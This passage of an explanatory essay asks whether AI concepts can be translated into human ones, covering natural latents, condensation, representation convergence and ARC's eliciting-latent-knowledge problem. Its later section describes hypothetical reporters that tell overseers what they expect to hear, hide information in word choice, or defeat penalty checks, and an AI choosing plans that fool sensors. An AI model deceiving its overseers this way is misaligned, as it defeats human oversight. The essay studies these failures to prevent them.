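The manager can fix her variable by dropping the coin toss, which leaves a natural latent in the original sense. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that something like this is always possible, even when the conditions hold only approximately. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw in the proof. A year later, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presented a new proof, which Lorell had produced with language models and checked in Lean. The proof establishes that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a variable that you can nearly recover from either observable, with a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic natural latent.

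That constant is too large for most purposes. A stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.001 bits would guarantee a recoverable one with an error of at most 1.77 bits, which is more information than the answer to a yes-or-no question can hold. In the replies, other researchers lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, which reduces the maximum error in this example to 0.096 bits. They also extended the result to any number of observables and found that the constant can't be lower than about 1.95.

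Lorell considers the proof unfit for human readers and hasn't written it out in prose. As with Demski's results, Lean may have verified a slightly different theorem from the one people wanted. However, a commenter had written a formal statement of the conjecture without using AI before the proof appeared. The proof establishes that version too, which is good evidence that it proves the intended theorem.

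### Condensation

The manager has many concepts, some about the whole town and others about a single street. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) deals with a whole system of latent variables at once. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it with an information desk where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The goal is only to minimize the amount of text fetched. For example, questions about fluids and populations might both need differential equations. Putting that material in one notebook with both tags saves the clerk from fetching it twice.

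In the formal theory, the questions are *given variables* and the notebooks are latent variables. The *contribution relation* specifies which latents contribute to which givens, and the latents that contribute to a given must together be enough to recover it. For a set Q of givens, the *simple score* adds up the entropies of the latents it calls on:

simple score of Q = Σ H(L), summed over every latent L that contributes to at least one given in Q

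The *conditioned score* counts only what a latent adds to the latents above it, meaning those that contribute to everything it contributes to and more:

conditioned score of Q = Σ H(L | latents above L), summed over the same latents

Neither score can be lower than the entropy of the givens in Q, because the latents must contain at least as much information as those givens. A *perfect condensation* is a set of latents whose conditioned score equals this minimum for every Q.

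Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words then follow, each equally likely to be either of two words on that topic: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. These are the simple scores, in bits, of three ways to organise this information:

| Latents | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
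| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement always reaches the minimum. The others store the topic more than once, so they exceed it whenever a question involves two copies of the topic.

Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same givens must correspond. The correspondence is between latents taken together with everything above them, not between single latents. To see why, suppose one person records each word as 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw", while another uses 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Knowing one person's digit doesn't help you guess the other's. But either digit identifies the word once you know the topic, so each person can translate the other's records by using the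 digit and the topic together.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Suppose two independent sensors are each equally likely to be on or off, and a light comes on when exactly one of them is on. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no two of them share any information that a common latent could hold. Storing each variable separately takes 3 bits, although 2 bits are enough to determine all three.

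When condensation is only approximate, information about one concept can leak into the latents around it. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore studies a looser standard, *almost perfect condensation*. Each latent must be recoverable from any large enough collection of the givens it contributes to, but need not be recoverable from each given alone. In his example, someone draws several biased dice from a bag and rolls them many times, but sees only the total of two dice each time. The bias of a die can be recovered from many totals together, but not from any single total.

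If two almost perfect condensations have latents that contribute to clearly different sets of givens, Eisenstat expects the latents to match one-to-one. Otherwise, each latent in one model corresponds to a small group of latents in the other. He illustrates this with a random walk, such as a water level that moves up or down by one unit every minute. One model might record the level at noon, three and six, while another records it at one, four and seven. No entry in one model matches an entry in the other, but a few entries from one together nearly determine each entry in the other. The manager may therefore find "a burst main on Mill Street" spread across several of the AI's latents. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples, and thinks that a visual scene, with large objects made up of smaller parts, may not allow even this looser matching between latents and small groups.

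### How the two theories fit together

You can turn a natural latent into a condensation by letting it contribute to every observable and storing each observable in full beneath it. The conditioned score then counts only the part of each observable that the natural latent doesn't determine. If the natural latent is approximate, the condensation's error is at most about twice the natural latent's error.

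Getting a natural latent from an approximate condensation is harder. Together, the latents that contribute to more than one given mediate between the givens, but you may need all the givens except one to recover them. You can recover them from each given alone only if almost everything shared by two or more givens is shared by all of them, as the topic is in Kirchner's example. When you can, the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the agreement between two condensations.

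Condensation is therefore the more general theory. It covers concepts with different scopes and the details peculiar to a single given, which natural latents leave out, but it guarantees only a looser match between the two models. Both theories assume that the two parties already share some observables or questions, and neither explains how the parties came to share them.

### Does the guarantee cover "safe to drink"?

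The manager's gauges don't guarantee that a translation for safety exists. When solvent got into the water supply, every reading was the same as in a safe week, so she couldn't have worked out whether the water was safe even from all the gauges together. Safety can also depend on a combination of readings, since a chlorine level that is high enough for clear water may be too low for cloudy water. An AI could therefore explain everything the gauges have in common without any variable for safety.

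But the result depends on which observables she chooses. Let X₁ be next week's hospital admissions from the north of the town and X₂ those from the south. Suppose serious contamination of the supply sends hundreds of people to hospital from both halves, and nothing else does. Then she could tell from either set of records whether the supply is seriously contaminated. If admissions in the two halves are otherwise unrelated, this variable is close to a natural latent. Any AI that could explain why admissions rise in both halves at once must then have latents that determine whether the supply is seriously contaminated, including with solvent.

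This suggests that the engineers should train the AI to predict hospital admissions as well as gauge readings, because an AI that models only the gauges has no admissions to explain. Even then, the guarantee covers only contamination that causes widespread illness within the week. If a contaminant causes disease twenty years later, X₁ and X₂ would have to be records from twenty years ahead. If it affects a single street, they would have to come from two groups of households on that street. It is much less clear whether broader values, such as the good of the town, have this form at all.

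### When the AI predicts better

The manager has a reason to defer to the AI only if it predicts better than she does, but the theorem assumes that they make the same predictions. Redundancy makes this worse, because if she can read the source off a single gauge, she doesn't need the AI to tell her what it is.

One way around this is to assume that they agree before the AI gets extra evidence. Suppose they start with the same probabilities for next week's admissions, and tonight the AI sees pressure data that the manager hasn't seen, which makes it a database expert in Hall's sense. Before tonight, contamination was a function of the AI's latent with probability 1, and that stays true whatever the AI learns. So she can apply the function to the AI's new probabilities and learn tonight what the hospital records would have shown her next week.

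But updating on evidence can ruin an approximate translation. Suppose the translation is wrong on 1 morning in 1,000, and the AI sees evidence that turns up on 1 morning in 100. If all the errors fall on those mornings, the translation is wrong on 10% of them. If the evidence is a rare warning that turns up on only 1 morning in 1,000, the translation could be wrong every time, and rare warnings are the ones she most needs to translate correctly.

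The proof uses only the AI's probabilities, so the manager and the AI can disagree as long as the AI is also certain that f₁(X₁) equals f₂(X₂). Suppose the manager thinks the river and the well are equally likely to be tonight's source, while the AI, which understands the pumps, gives the river 97%. Both are still certain that the two gauges will reveal the same source, so the source is still a function of the AI's latent. The AI can therefore predict much better than the manager and the translation is still guaranteed to exist, as long as her concept is redundant under its probabilities as well as hers.

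The translation fails if the AI knows something that undermines the concept. Suppose that on some nights the north gets river water and the south gets well water, which the manager has always thought impossible. On those nights "the source" is not one thing, so the AI's latents contain no single value for it. The manager would have to learn from the AI that there are two sources to ask about.

If the AI isn't quite certain that the two gauges match, the error bound still works, but it has to use the AI's own uncertainty. This uncertainty can be large even when two agents' predictions are close by *relative entropy*, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example. One agent is almost certain that a channel delivers a million-bit message unchanged, and the other is almost certain that the output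 is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, so their relative entropy is only about 50 bits. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and the second's is empty, even though both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

Some readers doubted that this is a fault in the theory. A single experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and it should change researchers' concepts even if its result takes few bits to state. The two agents also have very different expectations about the channel, despite the small relative entropy. If they saw one message go in and come out, whichever was wrong would immediately adopt the other's view. A disagreement like this would be unlikely to last between a manager and an AI that had watched the same gauges for years, but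 it could easily last if it were about events neither had seen.

One partial repair is to construct a latent for each agent by redrawing every observable at random from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given value implies about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. A similar bound holds in general, though it gets worse as the number of observables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* instead proposes blending several probability distributions and looking for a latent that stays natural when the proportions change. Such a latent is natural for each of the original distributions. If the manager blended her own predictions with the AI's and found one, both of them could use it as a concept despite their disagreements.

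### From existence to use

A function can exist without anyone being able to compute it in practice. If the AI's latent were the product of two huge prime numbers and the manager's were the smaller prime, her latent would be a function of the AI's, but computing it might take longer than the age of the universe.

When the latent is natural, she has a shortcut if the AI can generate a typical north reading for any given value of it. She can ask for one and see whether the water is soft or hard. In the exact case, every reading the AI could generate for that value gives the same answer, so one is enough. This method failed for solvent because the gauges don't reveal safety, but it is reliable for natural latents, which the observables do reveal. If the AI could also generate hospital admissions, she could use the same method to ask about contamination.

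The theorem doesn't identify which of the AI's several hundred numbers make up the latent, so she still has to work that out. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a more specific conclusion about language models from similar assumptions. It assumes that text comes from hidden concepts, that the next word depends on the earlier text only through those concepts, and that the earlier text almost determines what they are. If the possible next words are also varied enough, each of the model's internal representations is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. Researchers know how to search for linear mixtures, but the result depends on a fixed set of concepts having generated the text, which nobody has established for ordinary writing.

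Condensation leaves even more work to do. Demski notes that it counts only the effort of retrieval and ignores the effort of computation. Kirchner adds that it can score a set of concepts but gives no method for finding a good set. Every concept needs a scope, the set of observations it is about, and twenty gauges have over a million possible scopes. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, including GPT-2. On artificial data with known concepts, *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's state with a few active features at a time, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. They did worse than a much older statistical method when the shared concept was which of fifty words had come first, because they used their features for single words instead of dividing the list into broad groups.

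None of these experiments tested Eisenstat's main claim, that two sets of concepts that both score well are the same. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find.

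## Do separately trained systems form the same concepts?

The guarantees for natural latents and condensations hold only if both models' variables meet certain conditions. Whether the variables in real systems meet them is an empirical question, and two hypotheses offer some hope that they do.

According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many different learners in the same world will arrive at the same concepts, including most of the ones people use. Wentworth (2024) writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if this holds for a powerful AI, most human concepts would have a faithful and not very long translation into its ontology. A longer translation takes more precision to get right.

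*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to data such as photographs and sentences. The hypothesis concerns how networks arrange their inputs as a whole, so it doesn't by itself imply that they contain any particular human concept.

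### Why learners might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. A network that must do well at many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs. A larger network is more likely to reach the best of them. And training favours simple solutions, so large networks are less likely to end up with different complicated ones.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Suppose a network has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It does best if the similarity between its vectors for a and b, measured by their inner product, equals the following plus a constant:

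log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

For example, if rain and umbrellas each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05, they occur together 5 times as often as they would if they were independent, and their similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. If each event has exactly one picture and one word, the pictures occur together as often as the words do. A network trained only on pictures and another trained only on words will then learn the same similarities.

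This argument holds only if every observation identifies the event that produced it, which the town's gauges don't do when there is solvent in the water. Huh and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, language models matched vision models better when the captions were more detailed.

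They also restrict their argument to systems trained for many tasks, because a narrow system may do better with shortcuts. The manager's AI learned only to predict the town's readings, so even if the hypothesis is true, it gives her little reason to expect "safe to drink" to be one of the AI's variables.

### How to measure similarity

To compare two networks, researchers run both on the same inputs, or on matched inputs such as photographs and their captions, and then compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Comparing the internal numbers one by one would be pointless, because each network has its own arbitrary coordinates.

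Huh and colleagues mainly use a *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. For each input, they list the k inputs that the first network represents most similarly, do the same for the second network, and calculate the share of inputs that appear in both lists. The score is the average of these shares. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had higher scores with each other. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

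With ten neighbours, a score of 0.16 means the two lists share fewer than two inputs on average. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on a set of 1,024 inputs. So the agreement is well above chance, but most of each list still differs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

Other measures use the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. A popular one is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that it gives large networks higher scores by accident, for two reasons:

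- *Width.* The more coordinates a network has for a given number of inputs, the more of them line up with another network's by chance. For random vectors with as many coordinates as there are inputs, the linear version of CKA comes to about 0.5, even though the vectors have nothing in common.
- *Depth.* Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 32 layers in one and 24 in the other, they are reporting the highest of 768 scores, some of which will be high by luck.

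Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs so that captions no longer go with their photographs, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

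They then re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, which looked like strong evidence of convergence. After the correction, this fell to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As the language models improved, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. The same pattern appeared with video and text, though only for the larger video models.

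*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons of local with global agreement also differ in how they use distances. Nearest-neighbour scores, which are local, use only the order of the distances, while the usual global measures also depend on their sizes. Gröger and colleagues partly address this by using a local measure that depends on sizes, with which they found no agreement. Fully separating the two differences also requires a global measure that uses only order. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

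The more serious limitation for the manager is that an average score can hide the one distinction she needs. Suppose solvent is in the water on 1 morning in 1,000. One network separates those mornings from the safe ones, another mixes them together, and the two networks otherwise match perfectly. Their nearest-neighbour score could still be about 0.998.

### Translating without paired examples

If two networks arrange the same material in the same way, we might be able to match their vectors without knowing in advance which ones correspond. Similarly, two maps of the same islands can be matched without place names if the islands are irregular enough that there is only one way to lay one map over the other.

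Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a vector. They gave their method, vec2vec, vectors from two models for two separate sets of a million passages, so that it never saw both models' vectors for the same passage. It learned to map each model's vectors into a shared space and out again, under four requirements:

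1. A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from the target model's real vectors. A similar test applies within the shared space.
2. A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out nearly unchanged.
3. So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
4. Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

To test a translation, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target model was the one for the same passage. They also measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. These are some of their results:

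| Translation | Test passages | Cosine similarity | Correct vector nearest | Average rank of correct vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTR to E5 | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |
| GTR to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.73 | 13% | 711 |

The first result is remarkable because random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. Granite and GTR have different designs, and their untranslated vectors were not usefully similar. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors also kept enough meaning for another program to recover some content from 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

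The other rows show the method's limits. All the training passages came from one dataset, and the translation from GTR to E5 almost completely failed to identify medical records, although some other pairs of models identified them perfectly. The cosine similarity for GTR to E5 hardly changed, probably because medical records resemble one another and a vector in roughly the right region is close to all of them. The method also did much worse with CLIP, which was trained partly on images. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. In the pair of models they tested, removing either the third or the fourth requirement reduced performance to about chance.

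Matching by shape can't resolve an ambiguity when the possible interpretations all have the same shape. In the earlier example of the two alarms, a method like vec2vec could match the AI's variables to germs and solvent either way round, so the manager would still have to boil a sample to tell which is which.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Embedding models don't surpass human understanding of the texts they represent, but AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, plays better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

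The researchers searched for concepts as directions in the network's internal state. AlphaZero explores many continuations of a move and selects one. Using as few coordinates as possible, the researchers looked for a direction along which the selected continuation scored higher at every step than the rejected ones. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, hoping to find advanced ideas.

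The candidate concepts then went through two filters. In the first, an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet use a concept trained on positions illustrating it. The concept was kept only if this training improved that version's play in other positions illustrating the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the second, concepts were kept only if they were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

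Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying and 24 out of 52 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 to 7 out of 16.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, because the pawn's new position would make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had developed the bishop to a more natural square, and solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four after studying it. Another grandmaster, studying a different concept, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed one afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that much of the difference is in when AlphaZero treats a familiar idea as relevant.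 For instance, it leaves its king exposed in return for space more readily than people do.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some concepts from a system that outperforms them. But answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. The first filter also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

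### Shared data or a shared world?

The main objection to the convergence hypotheses is that current systems share a human source of data. Vision models learn from photographs of things people found worth photographing, and language models learn from what people wrote about the same things. If both kinds of model separate dogs from chairs, they may have learned a human way of sorting the world rather than a division any learner would find.

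Data selection can affect the concepts a network learns even when nobody labels anything inside it. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that, under certain assumptions, a learner can recover n basic concepts from n + 2 datasets, provided someone selected the datasets using those concepts.

Comparisons with people face the same objection. In language models, the distances between colour names resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues got a similar arrangement without text, from how often colours appear together in photographs. But the photographs are not fully independent evidence, because people built cameras to record the light that human eyes detect. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes testing whether the factors thought to drive models towards a shared representation also bring them closer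 to human brain activity. Even if they do, that evidence would not be fully independent either, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

One reply is that human categories aren't arbitrary. People have separate words for dogs and chairs because dogs and chairs differ in many ways, and a learner that ignored the difference would predict badly. On this view, human data reflect the structure of the world rather than imposing a different one.

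AlphaZero supports the reply more directly, because it never saw human games. Schut and colleagues used labelled positions to find directions in its internal state for human chess concepts, then tested them on new positions. The directions ordered these positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for the concepts used by Stockfish, another chess program. A random direction would be right about half the time. Pushing the network's state along the directions for strategic themes also improved its play on puzzles about them, which suggests that it uses those concepts. The agreement can't come from human games, but it could come from the shared task, since AlphaZero had the same board, rules and goal as human players.

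An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the world fixed and changing who chose the data. In the town, one network could learn from the engineers' gauges and the operators' notes, and another from sensors at random points in the pipes that record quantities no operator uses. The researchers would then look in both networks for two variables: the water's source (river or well), which affects readings all over the town, and the customer's billing district, which exists only on paper.

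If the agreement comes from the structure of the world, both networks should represent the source, but only the first should represent billing districts. If it comes from shared data, the second network should have no recognisable variable for either. The test should include networks with different designs, since similar learning algorithms could also lead to similar concepts. It should also use sensors that can reveal the source, because otherwise failing to find a variable for it would show only that the second network lacked information.

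### What to expect from more capable systems

Huh and colleagues expect networks to become more alike as they become more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, has written that an AI's thoughts are not built from our concepts and are "utterly alien". Wentworth thinks this is the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He argues that if natural abstraction failed badly, an AI couldn't faithfully follow instructions, because none of its concepts would robustly match what our words mean. In that case he would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point at about 10–20%.

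Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping. He expects an AI's purely predictive concepts to match ours in noticeable ways, and wouldn't be surprised if it had a concept of electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts tied to what the AI can do, and much less on concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. He puts human values in this last group, along with "easy to understand", which an AI that never experiences effort may have no use for. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether today's training methods could aim an AI at a concept even if its ontology contained it. Wentworth doubts this, because he doesn't expect those methods to do that either.

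Most of the evidence for convergence concerns images and text, where at least some agreement is expected. Much less of it concerns action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls convergence largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions. AlphaZero is one of the few relevant cases. It learned many concepts that human players use, but sometimes weighted them differently than people do.

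The trend with capability is also hard to extrapolate. The language models Gröger and colleagues tested (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than the best current systems. There is an obvious reason for a model to become more like us as it gets better at predicting human text. That reason may weaken once the model learns mainly from its own experiments, or needs distinctions that no person has made.

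## How could an AI be made to report what it knows in human terms?

Even if the AI's latent variables determine whether the water is safe to drink, the answer still has to be extracted from them. The obvious method is to train a second program to read the AI's internal state and answer the manager's questions in English, using questions she has answered herself. But the program can score perfectly on those questions by predicting what she would say, rather than by reading the answer from the latent variables.

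The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on AI alignment theory, named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief swap the diamond for a copy or tamper with the camera, but still produce a video that looks good. To predict such a video correctly, the AI must have represented the swap or the tampering somewhere. The problem is how to train the AI to report the swap or the tampering to people.

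### Two reporters that agree in training

Suppose the town's engineers let the AI choose overnight pumping schedules, which are lists of several hundred valve settings that the manager can't follow. The AI predicts the gauge readings for each schedule, and the pumps run the one whose readings look best to her. One schedule lowers the pressure near the dry cleaner's, which lets solvent seep into the mains. No gauge responds to solvent, so the predicted readings are perfect. The AI does represent the solvent, because it has learned to predict leaks months ahead, and solvent causes leaks by damaging rubber seals.

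Christiano and colleagues call the program that answers questions a *reporter*. Write ω for what the manager can observe, meaning the schedule and the readings, and q for her question. As before, s′ is a state of the AI's model, s is a state of hers, and c is the correct translation from one to the other. The reporter ought to give this answer:

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P_AI(s′ | ω)))

The AI infers its own state from the evidence, c carries the result into her model, and "Answer" turns the resulting probabilities into English. A reporter that works this way is a *direct translator*. The other reporter gives

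human simulator's answer = Answer(q, P_manager(s | ω))

This is a *human simulator*. It uses the earlier method of translating the AI's state as whatever the manager would infer from the observations, so it doesn't need c.

Say the AI gives the solvent state a probability of 0.9 on the night of the bad schedule. The direct translator reports a 0.9 probability that the water is unsafe. The manager would look at the normal readings and put it at 0.01, so the human simulator reports 0.01 and the schedule runs. On most other nights the two reporters agree:

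| Night | Readings | Manager's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Normal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Sewage in the mains | Alarming | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Solvent in the mains | Normal | Safe (wrong) | Unsafe | Safe |

If the engineers train only on nights like the first two, both reporters fit all the data. If the data include a few nights like the third, the wrong reporter, the human simulator, fits better. Out of 10,000 labelled nights with three unnoticed solvent leaks, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches all but three.

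Training might still produce the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on that, because a method that works on today's systems could stop working on more capable ones without much warning. They therefore treat the research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to describe a plausible situation, even an unlikely one, where it would produce a bad reporter. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, not that it will. They also ask that the method add little to the cost of training the AI, since developers under competitive pressure may not pay for an expensive one.

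### Training on harder examples

If the problem is that the manager knows too little, someone who knows more could provide the labels. An engineer could contaminate a test loop in a way the manager would miss, then label that night himself. A reporter that simulated the manager would get that label wrong. In the vault example, a human operator might exploit one of a hundred possible software flaws, while a human observer would think of only a few and miss the one the operator used.

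The breaker replies with a better simulator, a reporter that imitates an observer who has the same concepts as the operator but patiently checks all hundred flaws. It gets right every training example that the direct translator does, but it fails when the AI uses an effect that no person understands, such as an obscure way of corrupting a computer's memory. Labels from a better-placed human therefore help only with hazards that people can already describe.

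AI assistants might then teach people new concepts, so that an operator could label stranger cases. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants would be honest and do their best. They object that people and their assistants might still fall behind the AI when both have similar resources. The AI got its model by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors and doesn't have to produce a human-readable explanation. A program that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The proposal works only if human science could reach the AI's concepts with about the same resources.

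A more speculative method, *imitative generalization*, skips the science and searches directly for the change to a person's model that would let that person predict best. The manager might end up with a model as good as the AI's but with no variable for "safe to drink". She could then predict tomorrow's chlorine accurately and still not know how to label the water. The method works only if the best available model keeps her old variables while adding new ones.

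This leaves her where she started, with an excellent model in which she still has to find her own concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this special case *ontology identification*. They think people might quickly recognise the right correspondence between the model and their concepts, even if they could never have discovered the model themselves. Nobody has described a procedure for recognising it that would work whatever the model looked like.

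### Penalising the wrong reporter

The builder can also stop looking for data that separate the two reporters and prefer one of them for its internal structure.

A human simulator has to contain the manager's whole model, but a direct translator for a single question has to translate only a few concepts, so penalising complexity in training could favour the translator. For example, simulating the manager might take 50,000 bits of description, however large the AI is. If the AI has one variable for each kind of contaminant, translating "safe" might take 5,000 bits, and the penalty selects the direct translator. If the AI models the water as moving molecules, the translation might take 500,000 bits, and the penalty selects the simulator. The proposal therefore works only if the translation is shorter than the simulator. Wentworth's version of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts short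 translations for most human concepts, but in the worst case the hypothesis is false.

The motive for penalizing computation is similar. The simulator has to run through the manager's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the AI has already inferred. But if the AI's model has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, looking it up could take longer than simulating one person. The penalty therefore favors the translator only if the manager's concept depends on few of the AI's variables or her own reasoning is very slow. Christiano and colleagues leave this proposal partly open. Direct translation might still take less computation if the training set were full of problems that are hard to solve inside the human's model.

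It might also help to penalise reporters during training for depending on late steps in the AI's computation. The AI has to compute whether solvent gets in at two in the morning before it can compute the readings at six. A direct translator could answer after the first step, while a simulator would seem to need the readings. But a reporter can also stop early if it can already tell what the manager will believe. By midnight, the AI may have established that no sewage will enter and that the chlorine dose is correct. The readings will then be normal whether or not solvent gets in, so the manager's belief can be predicted before the AI has worked out whether she is right. A reporter that stops as soon as either question is settled will answer "safe" at midnight. This shortcut is quick and correct on ordinary nights, so training could reinforce it.

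Another approach is to penalise reporters that work with many different AIs. A simulator needs only the predicted readings, so it would work with any AI that predicted the same ones, whereas a translator would produce nonsense if someone rearranged the AI's variables. But the breaker can add a check to the simulator so that it produces nonsense unless it is attached to the expected AI. This check adds little complexity if the AI's model has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few simple laws would.

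People could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose two nearly identical schedules both let in solvent, but it clouds the water in only one. The simulator reports contamination only on the cloudy night, and someone who sees both answers might wonder why such a small change made the difference. To stay consistent, the simulator has to process cases together, which takes more computation. But a bad reporter can still produce whatever set of answers would pass the manager's checks. It might say that harmless minerals cloud the water on some nights. The computation this takes depends mainly on the manager's model, so for a large enough AI it could still be less than translating would take. Consistency is enough only if the manager's concepts are so tightly connected that no false story fits them all. Christiano and colleagues say their argument against this proposal is far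 from conclusive.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for further ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*, although most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered. One group of proposals would reward reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state when the readings stay the same, since a simulator's answers would not change. A bad reporter can satisfy this test by using the AI's state as a source of random numbers. If the manager thinks there is a 1% chance that the water is unsafe on a normal night, the reporter says "unsafe" on a random 1% of those nights, regardless of whether solvent is present.

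Another group of proposals would require the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the AI's internal state don't abruptly change its answers. For example, a thief might rob the vault repeatedly, putting a false screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. A human simulator would say "stolen" for every attempt up to that point and then switch to "safe", although almost nothing had changed in the room. A penalty for abrupt switches could catch this, but only if states that are close together in the AI's ontology are also close together in ours. They might not be if the AI stores the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one sentence barely changes the list but can greatly change what it describes, so the direct translator would be the one that switched abruptly.

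A third group of proposals would reward the reporter for answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the first AI's internal state. The reporter could then hide information for the other AI in its choice of words. Even if the rules leave it no choice of words, it could hide information in its answers to questions that nobody can check.

### What the Center has pursued since

Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that the problem has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of these methods as alternatives that the Alignment Research Center no longer pursued.

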